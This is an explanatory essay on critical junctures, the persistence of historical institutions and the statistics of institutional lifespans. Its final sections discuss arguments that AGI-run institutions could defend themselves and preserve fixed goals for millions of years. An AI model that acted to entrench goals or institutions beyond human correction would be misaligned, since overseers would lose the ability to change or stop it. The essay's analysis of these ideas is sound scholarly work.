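Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate these scores, because nobody can measure the probabilities precisely. They intend the formula to clarify what historians disagree about. They are less clear about what T₁ measures. In the formula, T₁ is the time until the outcome, but when they discuss January 1933 they compare one month with the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted. The regime was firmly in place long before those twelve years ended, so the two ways of counting would give quite different scores.

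### A customs official's suggestion

The European Union began as an organisation based on treaties between states, which gradually came to work much like a constitution. Capoccia and Kelemen compare two moments that might have been the critical juncture in this process.

One example is the negotiation of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. Article 177 allowed any national court with a case involving European law to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret that law, and it required courts of final appeal to ask. A low-level German customs official had suggested the procedure, and the governments that accepted it did not foresee its effects. The procedure brought the European court a steady flow of cases, which its judges used to build precedents for bolder rulings. National judges gained an ally in their domestic disputes, and people who disliked a national policy gained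 a new way to challenge it. Each group's use of the procedure gave the others more reason to use it.

The other candidate is a pair of rulings. In 1963 the court held that individuals could rely on European law in national courts, and in 1964 it held that European law overrides national law. The legal order could not have developed without these principles, but Capoccia and Kelemen give the rulings a much lower score. National courts and governments did not fully accept them until 1979, so the juncture would have lasted 16 years. The court also had a constant interest in extending its power and plenty of cases in which to do so, so it might well have made these rulings later if it had not made them then.

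This is a good test, and it should be applied to Article 177 too. Governments could have added a similar procedure in a later treaty, though they might have refused once they understood what it would do. The case also doesn't fit well with Capoccia and Kelemen's emphasis on powerful decision-makers. The governments made the choice without knowing it was important, and the idea came from a minor official, so Arthur might have called it a small event.

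### Critical antecedents

The score for the pension talks depends heavily on the starting figure of 20%. A historian who thought the scheme had an even chance before the talks would get a score of 0.6 instead of 1.5. How critical a juncture was therefore depends partly on antecedent conditions. In 2010 the political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argued against making contingency part of the definition of a critical juncture, because what came before may strongly shape what happens during it.

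They used the term "critical antecedents" for differences between cases that predate a juncture and combine with events during it to produce different long-term results. Suppose a country with strong unions and a country with weak unions fight in the same war. The war raises the chance of introducing national health insurance from 5% to 70% in the first country and from 5% to 20% in the second. Union strength is a critical antecedent because it makes a difference only in combination with the war. If strong unions had given the first country a 70% chance even without the war, they would be a rival explanation, and the war would explain nothing about that country.

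In *Critical Junctures*, a 2016 handbook chapter, Capoccia accepts that countries may differ in important ways before a critical juncture, but argues that such conditions often do not lead directly to a result. There was demand for parliamentary reform in Britain from the mid-18th century, but the Reform Act did not pass until 1832. The sociologist Thomas Ertman attributes its passage to a series of decisions by a few politicians, including Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington.

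Lipset and Rokkan had traced Catholic parties to conflicts between church and state, but the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas found that neither the Catholic Church nor conservative politicians wanted to create them. The parties grew out of the steps both took in response to liberal attacks on the church. In France conditions seemed right, but no such party emerged. These examples show that favourable conditions were not enough, though they may have been necessary.

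A related problem arises when something earlier causes both the juncture and its supposed effect, as the power of Brazil's landowners may have done. Collier and Munck (2022, *Introduction*) report David Waldner's argument that some well-known studies have not dealt adequately with possible "backdoor paths" of this kind. Waldner does not think defining junctures as contingent solves the problem. That seems right, since calling a choice contingent does not show that nothing earlier caused it.

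In the same collection, Rachel Beatty Riedl and Kenneth Roberts treat contingency as a matter of degree. They call a juncture generative if choices made during it explain more of the result, and activating if antecedent conditions explain more. This makes cases easier to compare. It also means that calling a period a critical juncture is no longer enough to establish contingency.

### Permissive and productive conditions

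A crisis may make change possible without determining what the change will be. In the working paper *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009), which led to a 2012 journal article, Soifer distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen constraints, from productive conditions, which make countries diverge while those constraints are loose. The period counts as a critical juncture only if something reinforces the divergence after the constraints return. In a later version, *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (2010), Soifer finds both kinds of condition in several classic studies.

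Roberts's work on Latin America's market reforms, summarised in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures* (Dunning 2017), is a useful illustration. By the 1980s the model of state-led development was exhausted, and governments came under pressure to open their markets. In Soifer's terms this was a permissive condition, and it was much the same throughout the region. But the party that carried out the reforms differed from country to country, partly through accidents of timing, and Roberts argues that these differences had lasting effects.

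In Brazil, Chile and Uruguay, conservatives led the reforms. Established parties of the left could oppose them, so voters who disliked the reforms had a party to support. In Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, centre-left or populist parties carried out policies that their own supporters had expected them to resist. Voters could no longer tell what these parties stood for, which gave challengers further to the left a chance to win them over. Who led the reforms would thus be a productive condition.

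An open period without productive conditions may end without lasting change, as happened when German unions and engineering firms failed to get a new apprenticeship law after the First World War. Soifer's distinction helps explain why a large shock can change little. It does not settle whether people's choices or background conditions matter more during a juncture, and Capoccia notes that Soifer calls himself "agnostic" about this.

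### "No legacy, no critical juncture"

Collier and Munck emphasise what follows a critical juncture. They define it as a major episode of institutional innovation that takes different forms in different cases and leaves a lasting legacy. In 2017 they summarised the last requirement as "no legacy, no critical juncture". A period that leaves no lasting legacy may still have been important, but it doesn't meet their definition.

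In David Collier's template, a researcher examines five steps: antecedent conditions, a cleavage or shock, the critical juncture, its aftermath and the legacy. During the aftermath, people contest the changes, which either take hold or collapse. In Brazil, the steps would be the landowners' power, the conflict over organised labour, Vargas's union laws, the contest for workers' votes after his fall, and the resulting ties between unions and parties.

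Separating the shock from the juncture prevents the common mistake of assuming that a dramatic event must have been a turning point. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock. If a critical juncture followed in the United States, as the political scientist Sidney Tarrow argues, it consisted of the later changes to the legal system.

Tarrow also compared the protests of the late 1960s in France, Italy and the United States. The protests were most explosive in France, but a conservative reaction reversed most of the changes there. They had more lasting effects in Italy and the United States. For Collier and Munck, then, France in 1968 was not a critical juncture. For Capoccia and Kelemen, it could have been a near miss if the people involved had real alternatives.

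| | Capoccia and Kelemen | Collier and Munck |
|---|---|---|
| **Must the institution change?** | No | Yes |
| **Must people have had real alternatives?** | Yes | Not by definition; research should establish how free they were |
| **Must the effects last?** | Yes, for much longer than the juncture | Yes, and they must sustain themselves |

Part of this disagreement is about words, since Collier and Munck could study the same near misses for comparison and call them something else. But they also have a substantive reason for requiring that a critical juncture involve change. Every cause has earlier causes, so a historian can always go further back, and Munck argues that a rapid, large break with lasting effects gives the explanation a reasonable place to start. A near miss offers no such starting point, but a researcher who looks only for breaks will tend to overlook the decisions that prevented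 them.

Capoccia also discusses countries where legacies seldom form at all. Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo point out that people invest in rules only if they expect them to last. Where governments often replace or ignore the rules, people don't build careers and organisations around them, so the next government can replace them easily. The Dominican Republic's 15 constitutions in 52 years seem to fit this pattern. Each new constitution may have involved an open choice, but it would be odd to call all 15 critical junctures.

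### Was it bound to happen?

To estimate a probability jump, a historian has to believe that the outcome might not have happened. Some methodologists reject this for single cases. Mahoney argued in 2008 that once an outcome has occurred, its real probability is 1, even if someone might have estimated it lower beforehand. On this view, research on individual cases should look for necessary and sufficient causes rather than causes that raise a probability.

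Dunning calls this the "inevitability framework" and thinks it unsuitable for studying critical junctures, mainly because researchers should treat inevitability as a possible finding rather than assume it. Researchers also want to know whether an outcome was likely or lucky, as officers do when they review a successful military mission. Dunning counted the words Collier and Collier used about the eight countries. They called things "likely" 13 times and "more likely" 10 times, and also wrote about what was necessary or sufficient.

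The objection is serious for anyone who uses Capoccia and Kelemen's measures. If Hitler's appointment already had a probability of 1 at the start of January 1933, no decision that month could have made it more likely, and the probability jump would be zero, as it would be for every other event in history. Mahoney's view is easier to defend as a claim about how the world works than as advice to historians, who have to compare what people did with what they might have done.

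Mahoney's later work with Laura García-Montoya gives contingency a larger role. *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (2020) defines a critical event as one that is both contingent and causally important for an outcome in a particular case. Researchers judge an event's contingency by asking how far existing theories would have predicted it. They judge its causal importance by using counterfactual cases to ask whether the outcome would have happened without the event and whether the event was enough to produce it. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* describes these as an event's permissive and productive roles, which resemble Soifer's two kinds of condition.

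Dunning and Mahoney still disagree about what a cause is, but in practice both would now have a researcher investigate how likely an event was before it happened. The answer will depend on which theories the researcher accepts, as it did under Mahoney's earlier definition of contingency.

### Judging a juncture before it is over

The definitions differ most in practice when a period is still under way. An observer who follows Capoccia and Kelemen can already study which options people in power are considering, who could block them and whether the usual constraints have weakened. The findings are evidence of whether choices matter more than they did before. But the definition also requires choices to matter less afterwards and their effects to outlast the juncture, which the observer can only forecast.

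Under Collier and Munck's approach, an observer has to wait for a legacy before identifying a critical juncture, so any claim that one is under way now, including one about AI, can only be a hypothesis. A few years of stability would add little support. A new institution with a 2% chance of ending each year has an 82% chance of lasting its first ten years, while one with a 0.1% yearly chance of ending has a 99% chance. Both kinds will usually look secure after a decade, but after a century most of the first kind would be gone and 90% of the second would remain.

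The 2017 *Symposium on Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* includes a disagreement about how long to wait before judging whether a period was a critical juncture. Roberts had revised his argument about Latin America several times as events unfolded. The differences between party systems became visible only when left-wing governments came to power across the region in the early 2000s, and he published his book in 2014. Two other contributors, Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman, thought this was too early, because later events might weaken his case.

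Boas nevertheless thought early evidence could rule out some claims. Roberts's argument, for example, depended on countries diverging, so it would have failed immediately if the parties had changed in the same way everywhere. The countries did diverge, so his hypothesis survived, but that did not show that the new pattern would last.

Later events have partly supported the warning. Roberts had found stable party competition in Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. The party that led much of Brazil's market reform was one of the two main contenders in all six presidential elections from 1994 to 2014, but it won less than 5% of the vote in 2018. In Chile, neither of the coalitions that had governed since 1990 reached the presidential run-off in 2021. Uruguay's parties remained stable. It is hard to say whether twenty years is long enough for a legacy, because Collier and Munck ask how long a legacy must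 last but do not set a minimum.

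## 2001 to 2026: measuring how long institutions and their effects last

Since about 2001, economists have linked present incomes and attitudes to institutions that began centuries ago. Other researchers have recorded when constitutions, empires and democracies began and ended. The two bodies of evidence may lead to different conclusions about persistence, because an institution's effects can last much longer than the institution itself.

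### Settlers, mines and present incomes

Rich countries usually protect property better than poor ones, but they can also afford better courts, so the comparison does not show whether wealth or secure property came first. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to separate cause from effect using the death rates of early European arrivals in 64 former colonies. Where Europeans died in large numbers, as in much of West Africa, few settled, and colonial governments set up institutions for extracting wealth. Where they survived, as in New Zealand, many settled and wanted property rights like those at home. They argued that both kinds of institution outlasted colonial rule.

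The death rates serve as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Acemoglu and colleagues first used the old death rates to predict how well each country protected investors against expropriation in 1985–95, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then compared the predicted scores with incomes in 1995. Each extra predicted point was associated with an income about two and a half times as high. Nigeria scored 5.6 and Chile 7.8, a gap that would make Chile seven or eight times as rich as Nigeria, though its income was actually about 11 times as high. In their 2000 working paper, they attributed about three-quarters of the income differences among former colonies to institutions.

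The mortality data are a weak point. The economist David Albouy, in *An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data* (2008), pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries had rates taken from other countries. The figures also mixed deaths among labourers, bishops and soldiers, who were often on campaign. Once he allowed for these problems, the link between mortality and property rights was no longer robust. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that a few extreme death rates might matter, but replied that, if anything, limiting their influence strengthened the results.

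Better data would not settle whether settler mortality affected income only through institutions, because settlers also brought schooling, skills and trading contacts. *Persistence*, Voth's (2020) survey of this research, describes a relevant study by Louis Putterman and David Weil. They found that a long history of statehood predicts present incomes much better when it is measured for the places people's ancestors came from than for the places where people now live. If so, migrants brought something with them that a study of colonial institutions alone could miss.

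Comparing neighbouring districts avoids some of these problems. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied the mita, a system of forced labour that Spain ran in Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. Only districts inside a fixed boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men each year to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Dell used a regression discontinuity design to compare places close to either side of the boundary, where the land and climate were similar. One set of estimates covered about 1,500 households within 100 kilometres of the boundary. She found that the mita lowers household consumption today by around 25% and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about six percentage points.

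### How an effect can outlast its cause

The mita's forced mine labor ended two centuries ago, so something else must sustain any remaining difference. Dell traced the mita's effect through land, schools and roads. Spain discouraged large estates inside the mita boundary because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Landowners outside it had secure titles and the political connections to get roads built. Districts inside ended up with less schooling and poorer roads, and more of their people still farm mainly to feed themselves. In Stinchcombe's terms, the mita is a historical cause, and its effect had passed to other institutions before the forced labor ended.

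This account conflicts with the usual view of large landowners in Latin America as an obstacle to development. But Dell's study compares large estates with villages that the state had drained of labour, so it does not show that estates were better than secure small farms would have been.

An institution's effects can also outlast it through buildings and roads. Voth describes research by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch on Roman towns. Britain's towns collapsed after the legions left, and when towns grew again in the Middle Ages, people often built them in places with good access to rivers or the coast. Because French towns never disappeared, many stayed on Roman sites that were worse for trade. Moving a town would have cost a great deal at once, while the benefits would have arrived over centuries, so each generation found it cheaper to stay.

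Parents can pass on attitudes, but their influence seems to fade quickly over the generations. In a German survey that Voth cites, parents' answers about trust and risk helped to explain 7 to 11% of the variation in their grown children's answers, which is a correlation of very roughly 0.3. If each generation learned only from its parents, the correlation would fall to 0.09 with grandparents and below 0.01 after four generations. Even a correlation of 0.9 per generation would fall to 0.12 after twenty generations. Towns may hold on to attitudes better than families do, because children also learn from neighbours and schools, and Voth notes that simple parent–child correlations may understate long-run transmission. Still, evidence that children resemble their parents is not enough to show that an attitude lasted six centuries.

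Some effects that seem to have persisted have in fact been revived. Ottoman armies attacked many Austrian towns on their way to besiege Vienna in 1529 and 1683. For most of the 20th century these towns were no further to the right than others. In 2005 the far-right Freedom Party drew on memories of the sieges as it began to campaign against letting Turkey join the European Union, and it gained more support in the towns that had been attacked. A researcher who compared the attacks with recent votes would find a correlation across more than three centuries, although the effect on voting had been absent for much of that time.

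### Neighbours that resemble one another

These studies share a statistical problem. Places near each other tend to be alike in income, religion, climate and much else, so a map of any one of these may have only a few large areas of high and low values. Even if two such maps show unrelated things, such as income and medieval heresy trials, there is a good chance that the high areas on one will line up with either the high or the low areas on the other.

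In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, the economic historian Morgan Kelly (2019) measured how often unrelated variables appear related because nearby places resemble each other. He scattered 200 imaginary places over a square, gave each place two unrelated values that varied smoothly across the map, and tested whether one predicted the other. Researchers generally call a result significant if its t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 2. When places are independent, unrelated values pass this test about 5% of the time. When places resembled each other over distances of up to about a third of the square's width, the values passed nearly half the time. To keep false positives to 5%, Kelly would have had to require a t of 5.5.

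Kelly then took the leading result from each of 27 published studies and replaced either the historical cause or the modern outcome with this kind of artificial noise. Only about a quarter of the results were robust. Acemoglu and colleagues' result held up well, but Dell's did not. The version of her comparison that Kelly tested showed a 28% gap in consumption, and artificial consumption figures with no connection to the mita produced a gap at least that large in 70% of runs. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly added basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. In a 2021 paper on twenty studies, he found few that did much better than noise.

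Voth, who had co-written two of the criticised studies, objected that Kelly had tested the wrong regressions: papers usually start with a simple comparison and then add controls, and Kelly had tested the simple version. One criticised study, by Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann, linked Protestantism to literacy in 19th-century Prussia. In its simple version, noise did better than Protestantism 56% of the time. With the full controls, which in effect compared counties within the same district, the figure fell to 1%. Voth concluded that most of the problem Kelly had identified was "a myth".

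This was a fair objection to the 2019 paper, but a later version largely answers it. In that version, also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) re-examined 30 studies, choosing the regressions with the most controls. Timothy Conley had devised a standard correction for spatial correlation, which Voth had defended as sufficient. Conley and Kelly first added simple geographical trends and changed nothing else. Ten of the 30 results were then no longer significant at the 5% level. The p-value, the chance of seeing a link at least as strong if there were no real effect, rose from below 0.001 to 0.25 for Acemoglu and colleagues' result and from 0.001 to 0.32 for Dell's.

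Conley and Kelly's full method first fits a flexible surface to the broad geographical pattern and removes that pattern. It then divides the map into a few large regions, usually four, and bases the margin of error on differences between them. With this method, only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. One linked the Spanish Inquisition's activity to incomes in Spain today, and the other linked folklore to trust. The p-value for the Prussian result was 0.12.

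In 2019 Kelly counted the result of Acemoglu and colleagues among the robust ones. He had compared it with noise that had no overall trend, so a poor country was as likely to appear in Europe as in Africa. The later paper, which reached a different verdict, controlled for latitude and world region. These controls remove the large contrast between, say, North America and sub-Saharan Africa, which might reflect climate or many other things. But if colonial institutions made whole regions rich or poor, the controls also remove part of the effect being studied. Sixty-four countries are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

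Conley and Kelly conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". A method that relies on four regions needs a t statistic of about 3.2 for significance at the 5% level, so it will miss many real effects. Their conclusion seems right for most of the global comparisons. A regional study can add archival evidence about each step, as Dell did with land and roads. Her case now depends more on those records than on the size of the gap at the border.

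The two sides have since moved closer on method. In *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions*, Becker, Boll and Voth (2025) accept that the usual corrections fail when places resemble each other strongly enough. They reproduce an example with two unrelated artificial variables spread over 722 American districts. One appears to explain a third of the variation in the other, with a t-statistic above 4 even after a standard correction. They also provide tests for the problem and ways to remove it.

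Researchers also continue to argue about the historical data. Nico Voigtländer and Voth found that German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were more anti-Semitic in the 1920s and 1930s. Joseph Francis recoded their sources with large language models and argued that the finding was fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) replied that none of their conclusions changed even with his coding. The dispute concerns what happened in each town, so no correction for spatial correlation could settle it.

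Published studies are also a selected group. Voth points out that witch-hunting would be as plausible a cause of present attitudes to women as pogroms are of later anti-Semitism, yet he knew of no paper reporting such a link. Someone may have looked for one, found nothing and not published the result. Twenty historical variables and 20 modern outcomes make 400 possible pairs, of which about 20 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

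### From lasting effects to lifespans

Peru has had about a dozen constitutions since independence. If Dell is right, a boundary that Spanish officials drew in the 16th century has mattered through all of them. A list of constitutions would therefore show that the country was unstable, but not that its inequalities persisted. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a particular institution will survive needs a record of when such institutions ended, not just evidence of their effects.

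Such records can be used to estimate the hazard rate, an institution's yearly chance of ending. The simplest estimate is the number of endings divided by the total number of years the institutions have lasted. If ten constitutions have been in force for a total of 200 years and four have ended, the hazard is 4/200, or 2% a year. The calculation has to include the six still in force. Averaging only the lifespans of the four that ended would probably make constitutions look too fragile, because the longest-lasting ones are often still in force.

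Suppose the hazard is constant at h per year. Dividing each year into n short intervals gives a chance of about 1 − h/n of surviving each one, and so (1 − h/n) to the power nt of surviving t years. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

survival to year t = exp(−ht)

If an institution has a constant hazard h, its mean life is 1/h. With a mean of 220 years, h is 1/220, or about 0.45% a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is exp(−1,000/220), or about 1%, and the chance of surviving a million years, which some writers on AI discuss, is practically zero. Because the hazard is constant, the expected remaining life is still 220 years for an institution that has already lasted 500.

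The mean alone gives little information about very long lives. The table compares three invented groups with the same mean life of 220 years. In the first, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to the square root of age, and in the last it rises in proportion to age.

| Hazard as the institution ages | Chance of surviving 220 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 24% | 5% |
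| Stays level | 37% | 1% |
| Rises | 46% | About 1 in 11 million |

Increasing returns alone would make the hazard fall with age. If the hazard stays level or rises, increasing returns may still be present, but something else must be offsetting them.

### National constitutions

Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected the dates of national constitutions written since 1789 and found that the typical one lasts about 19 years. They counted a constitution as ending when a country replaced or suspended it, but not when the country only amended it.

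They estimate that about 7% of constitutions end within two years, half end within 18 years, and 19% last at least 50. These figures imply a hazard of about 3.6% a year for the first two years, 3.9% from then until year 18, and 3% between years 18 and 50. The hazard is therefore nearly constant for the first 18 years and somewhat lower after that. If it had stayed at its average over the first 18 years, 15% of constitutions would have reached 50 years instead of 19%.

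That modest fall could come from self-reinforcement, as lawyers, courts and parties adapt to the rules. It could also appear even if no constitution became more secure, because the fragile ones tend to fail first. Suppose that half of all constitutions have a constant hazard of 8% a year and the other half 1%. The average hazard at the start is 4.5%. After thirty years, only 9% of the fragile ones remain but 74% of the durable ones do, so the average hazard among the survivors is 1.8%. A falling hazard is therefore poor evidence for increasing returns unless the researcher can account for initial differences between institutions.

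Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had taken part in writing them, if the text was detailed, and if they were fairly easy to amend. The last finding qualifies Pierson's point about rules that protect the status quo. A strict amendment rule makes each clause harder to change, but it may leave people who want a change with no option except to replace the whole document. Some constitutions have lasted because people changed their contents, so a constitution's long life can hide a good deal of the layering and conversion that Mahoney and Thelen describe.

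### Empires and premodern states

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), by the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman, examined how long 41 ancient empires lasted, using dates compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. The average was 220 years. The lifespans fitted a constant-hazard formula, which implies that an empire's risk of collapse did not change with age. Arbesman compared this pattern with those for species and firms.

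Arbesman's sample of 41 empires is too small to show precisely whether the hazard is constant. A hazard that rose by about 40% each time an empire's age quadrupled, or fell by a similar amount, would be hard to distinguish from a constant one. The data do make it unlikely that empires became dramatically more secure with age.

Marten Scheffer is an ecologist who studies sudden change in complex systems. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), he and his colleagues applied survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggested that states might become more vulnerable through environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality or institutions that enriched an elite at everyone else's expense.

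This rise in risk is evidence against the idea that self-reinforcement dominated in these states. Sorting, in which the most fragile states drop out early, can make a constant risk look as if it is falling, but it cannot explain a rise. If anything, it means the risk to individual states rose more steeply than the average suggests. The result fits Greif and Laitin's idea of self-undermining institutions, such as the peace in Genoa that made the city worth fighting over. But lifespans alone cannot show that their mechanism was responsible, since greater rewards for seizing power, exhausted soil, or a larger and more expensive army could each produce the same pattern.

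Missing records could explain part of the rise. If states lasted 220 years on average and their risk of ending were constant, about 9% would end within their first twenty years. Many of these would have left few inscriptions or chronicles. If historians overlooked most of them, young states would look safer than they were. But missing records explain a rise that continued for two centuries less convincingly, because historians would also need to have overlooked many states that lasted a hundred years or more.

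How researchers choose their cases also affects their estimates. A long-lived empire is more likely than a short-lived one to exist in any given year. If empires have the same chance of ending each year and last 220 years on average, those that exist in a randomly chosen year will have an average total lifespan of 440 years. Lists of the most famous empires probably have a similar bias. Someone who judged the durability of political institutions from Rome, Byzantium and Venice would greatly overestimate it.

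Arbesman's and Scheffer's results are not directly comparable because the two studies counted different things. A state can outlast its dynasty, and a government can survive the loss of most of its territory. When one Chinese dynasty replaced another, a researcher might record the death of a state, even though much of the bureaucracy and its methods often carried on. Counting each dynasty separately gives many short lifespans instead of one very long one for the imperial system. What a study counts has to match the claim it is used to support, so evidence on how long dynasties lasted is a poor guide to how long an examination system or a legal code might last.

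### Modern democracies and separate causes of death

Age is also easy to confuse with date. Communist constitutions across Eastern Europe ended within a few years of one another around 1989, whatever their age, because the Soviet Union stopped defending the governments behind them. Many of these governments were about forty years old, so a researcher who looked only at age might wrongly conclude that ageing makes governments more likely to fall at around forty.

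The political scientist Milan Svolik dealt with some of these problems in two studies of democracies. *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008) allowed that some democracies might be secure while others had only been lucky so far. Svolik found that a country's wealth, its type of executive and its previous kind of dictatorship affected whether its democracy became secure. Among democracies that were not yet secure, the timing of a collapse depended on recessions instead. Methods that ignored the difference between the two groups had underestimated the risk to young democracies and overestimated the risk to old ones.

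Svolik later separated the ways democracies end. In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), he found that the risk of a military coup fell sharply and durably in democracies that survived about two decades, but the risk that an elected leader would dismantle democracy from within did not fall comparably. Neither the average lifespan of democracies nor any single hazard rate would show this difference.

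The distinction between coups and takeovers by elected leaders matters for forecasts because the two risks add up. Suppose a young democracy has a 2% yearly risk of a coup and a 1% yearly risk of a takeover by its own leader. If the risk of a coup falls to 0.2% after twenty years, the total risk falls from 3% to 1.2%, and the democracy's expected remaining life rises from 33 years to 83. Eliminating the remaining risk of a coup would raise it only to 100 years, because the 1% risk of a takeover by the leader would remain.

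## 2008 to 2022: the argument that AI could remove the causes of institutional decay

An institution that is safe from one danger, such as coups, still faces all the others. Some writers argue that advanced AI could remove nearly all these dangers at once. An earlier version of the argument was about totalitarian states and focused on one risk, the death of the leader.

### The succession problem

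In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian states had been short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's regime lasted 12 years and fell only to foreign armies. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were secure in power even while millions of their people starved. Their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming. Caplan concluded that new leaders had become unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to totalitarian policies, even though their states could have sustained them.

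He attributed this largely to comparison with other countries. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea did, but it would fall behind its rivals in technology and eventually in military strength. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

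Caplan doubted that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian regimes. He argued that after Stalin, the Soviet state had kept its citizens afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and that the real danger to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He thought brain scans or genetic tests might keep those people out, and longer lives for leaders might make successions rare. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years. His estimate was 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and 0.1% if it did not fall.

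Caplan admits that these are guesses, and little historical evidence supports them. He counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, so a totalitarian state can survive a succession without new technology.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used data on political leaders to estimate how much ageing shortens dictators' rule. He described the result in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). He modelled how an authoritarian leader's chance of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of ageing. Without it, the average dictator in the model ruled for only four years longer than the usual 12 or so. Most dictators lose power to the ambitious people around them, and relatively few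 die at home in bed.

The average is a poor guide to the most secure dictators, however. If the yearly risk of losing power were constant, raising the average rule from 12 years to 16 would raise the chance of ruling for a century from about 1 in 4,000 to about 1 in 500. Wiblin and Harris report Caplan's view that a Stalin who did not age would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. That implies a risk of about 0.3% a year since 1953, compared with 6% for Sandberg's average dictator. Stalin's risk was probably well below average because he had killed most of his rivals, but an 80% chance of avoiding a successful plot for 65 years seems high.

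Nyrup, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Better medicine is one possible explanation, but dictators may also have become better at holding on to power.

### What *AGI and Lock-in* claims

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, extended the argument from dictators to any institution with a goal, including a democracy. They assume that AGI exists, and that it is about as capable as a human, not far more so. They then make three claims:

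- People could preserve detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
- With enough investment, people could build institutions run by AGI that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for an end.
- If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

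Their definition of lock-in differs from an earlier one by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The precipice* (2020), Ord described human extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia as ways of becoming locked into a bad set of futures. He defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", which raises the question of who would be unable to change them. If an AI government had the power to abolish a state religion, but its designers had made sure it would never want to, it is unclear whether the religion would be locked in by Ord's definition.

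Finnveden and colleagues avoid the question by defining lock-in as a fall in uncertainty. An important feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if many outcomes had more than a trivial probability before then and far fewer do afterwards. The state religion is locked in if it will almost certainly continue, whether or not anyone could abolish it. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations. They acknowledge the drawback that this definition covers both a ruler who makes his first ideas permanent and a society that has debated for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind.

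All three claims concern what people could build, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone would build it. Some rulers have wanted permanence. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and put up monuments with names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". The old religion gradually returned after he died.

They also argue that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability passes 99% within 5,000 years. This argument works only if the yearly chance stays above some minimum, because if it shrinks fast enough, the total probability may stay low. They reply that a world in which stable states had become permanently unlikely would already have stabilised to some degree. That is true, but a world that reliably avoided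 locking in its values would be stable only in that respect.

### Keeping a goal unchanged

Storage is the simplest part of the proposal. A computer can keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. The resources needed grow in proportion to the number of copies, but errors become exponentially rarer.

In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory to calculate how well extra copies would preserve data. A single bit, left alone, has a 0.4% chance of remaining unchanged for a billion years. With three copies of each bit and a daily reset, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still collect a million errors or more over that time. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact. Keeping five such stores in different places would protect against fires and earthquakes,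 but would require 25 times the original storage.

A commenter, Trammell, asked whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, would need this protection. The example also assumes that someone keeps replacing the hardware, but an institution that could not do this would already have failed.

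Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal as a mind rather than a text. The mind could be a computer emulation of a human brain or an AGI that had discussed many difficult cases with the founders. It could be asked about a new technology, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of one.

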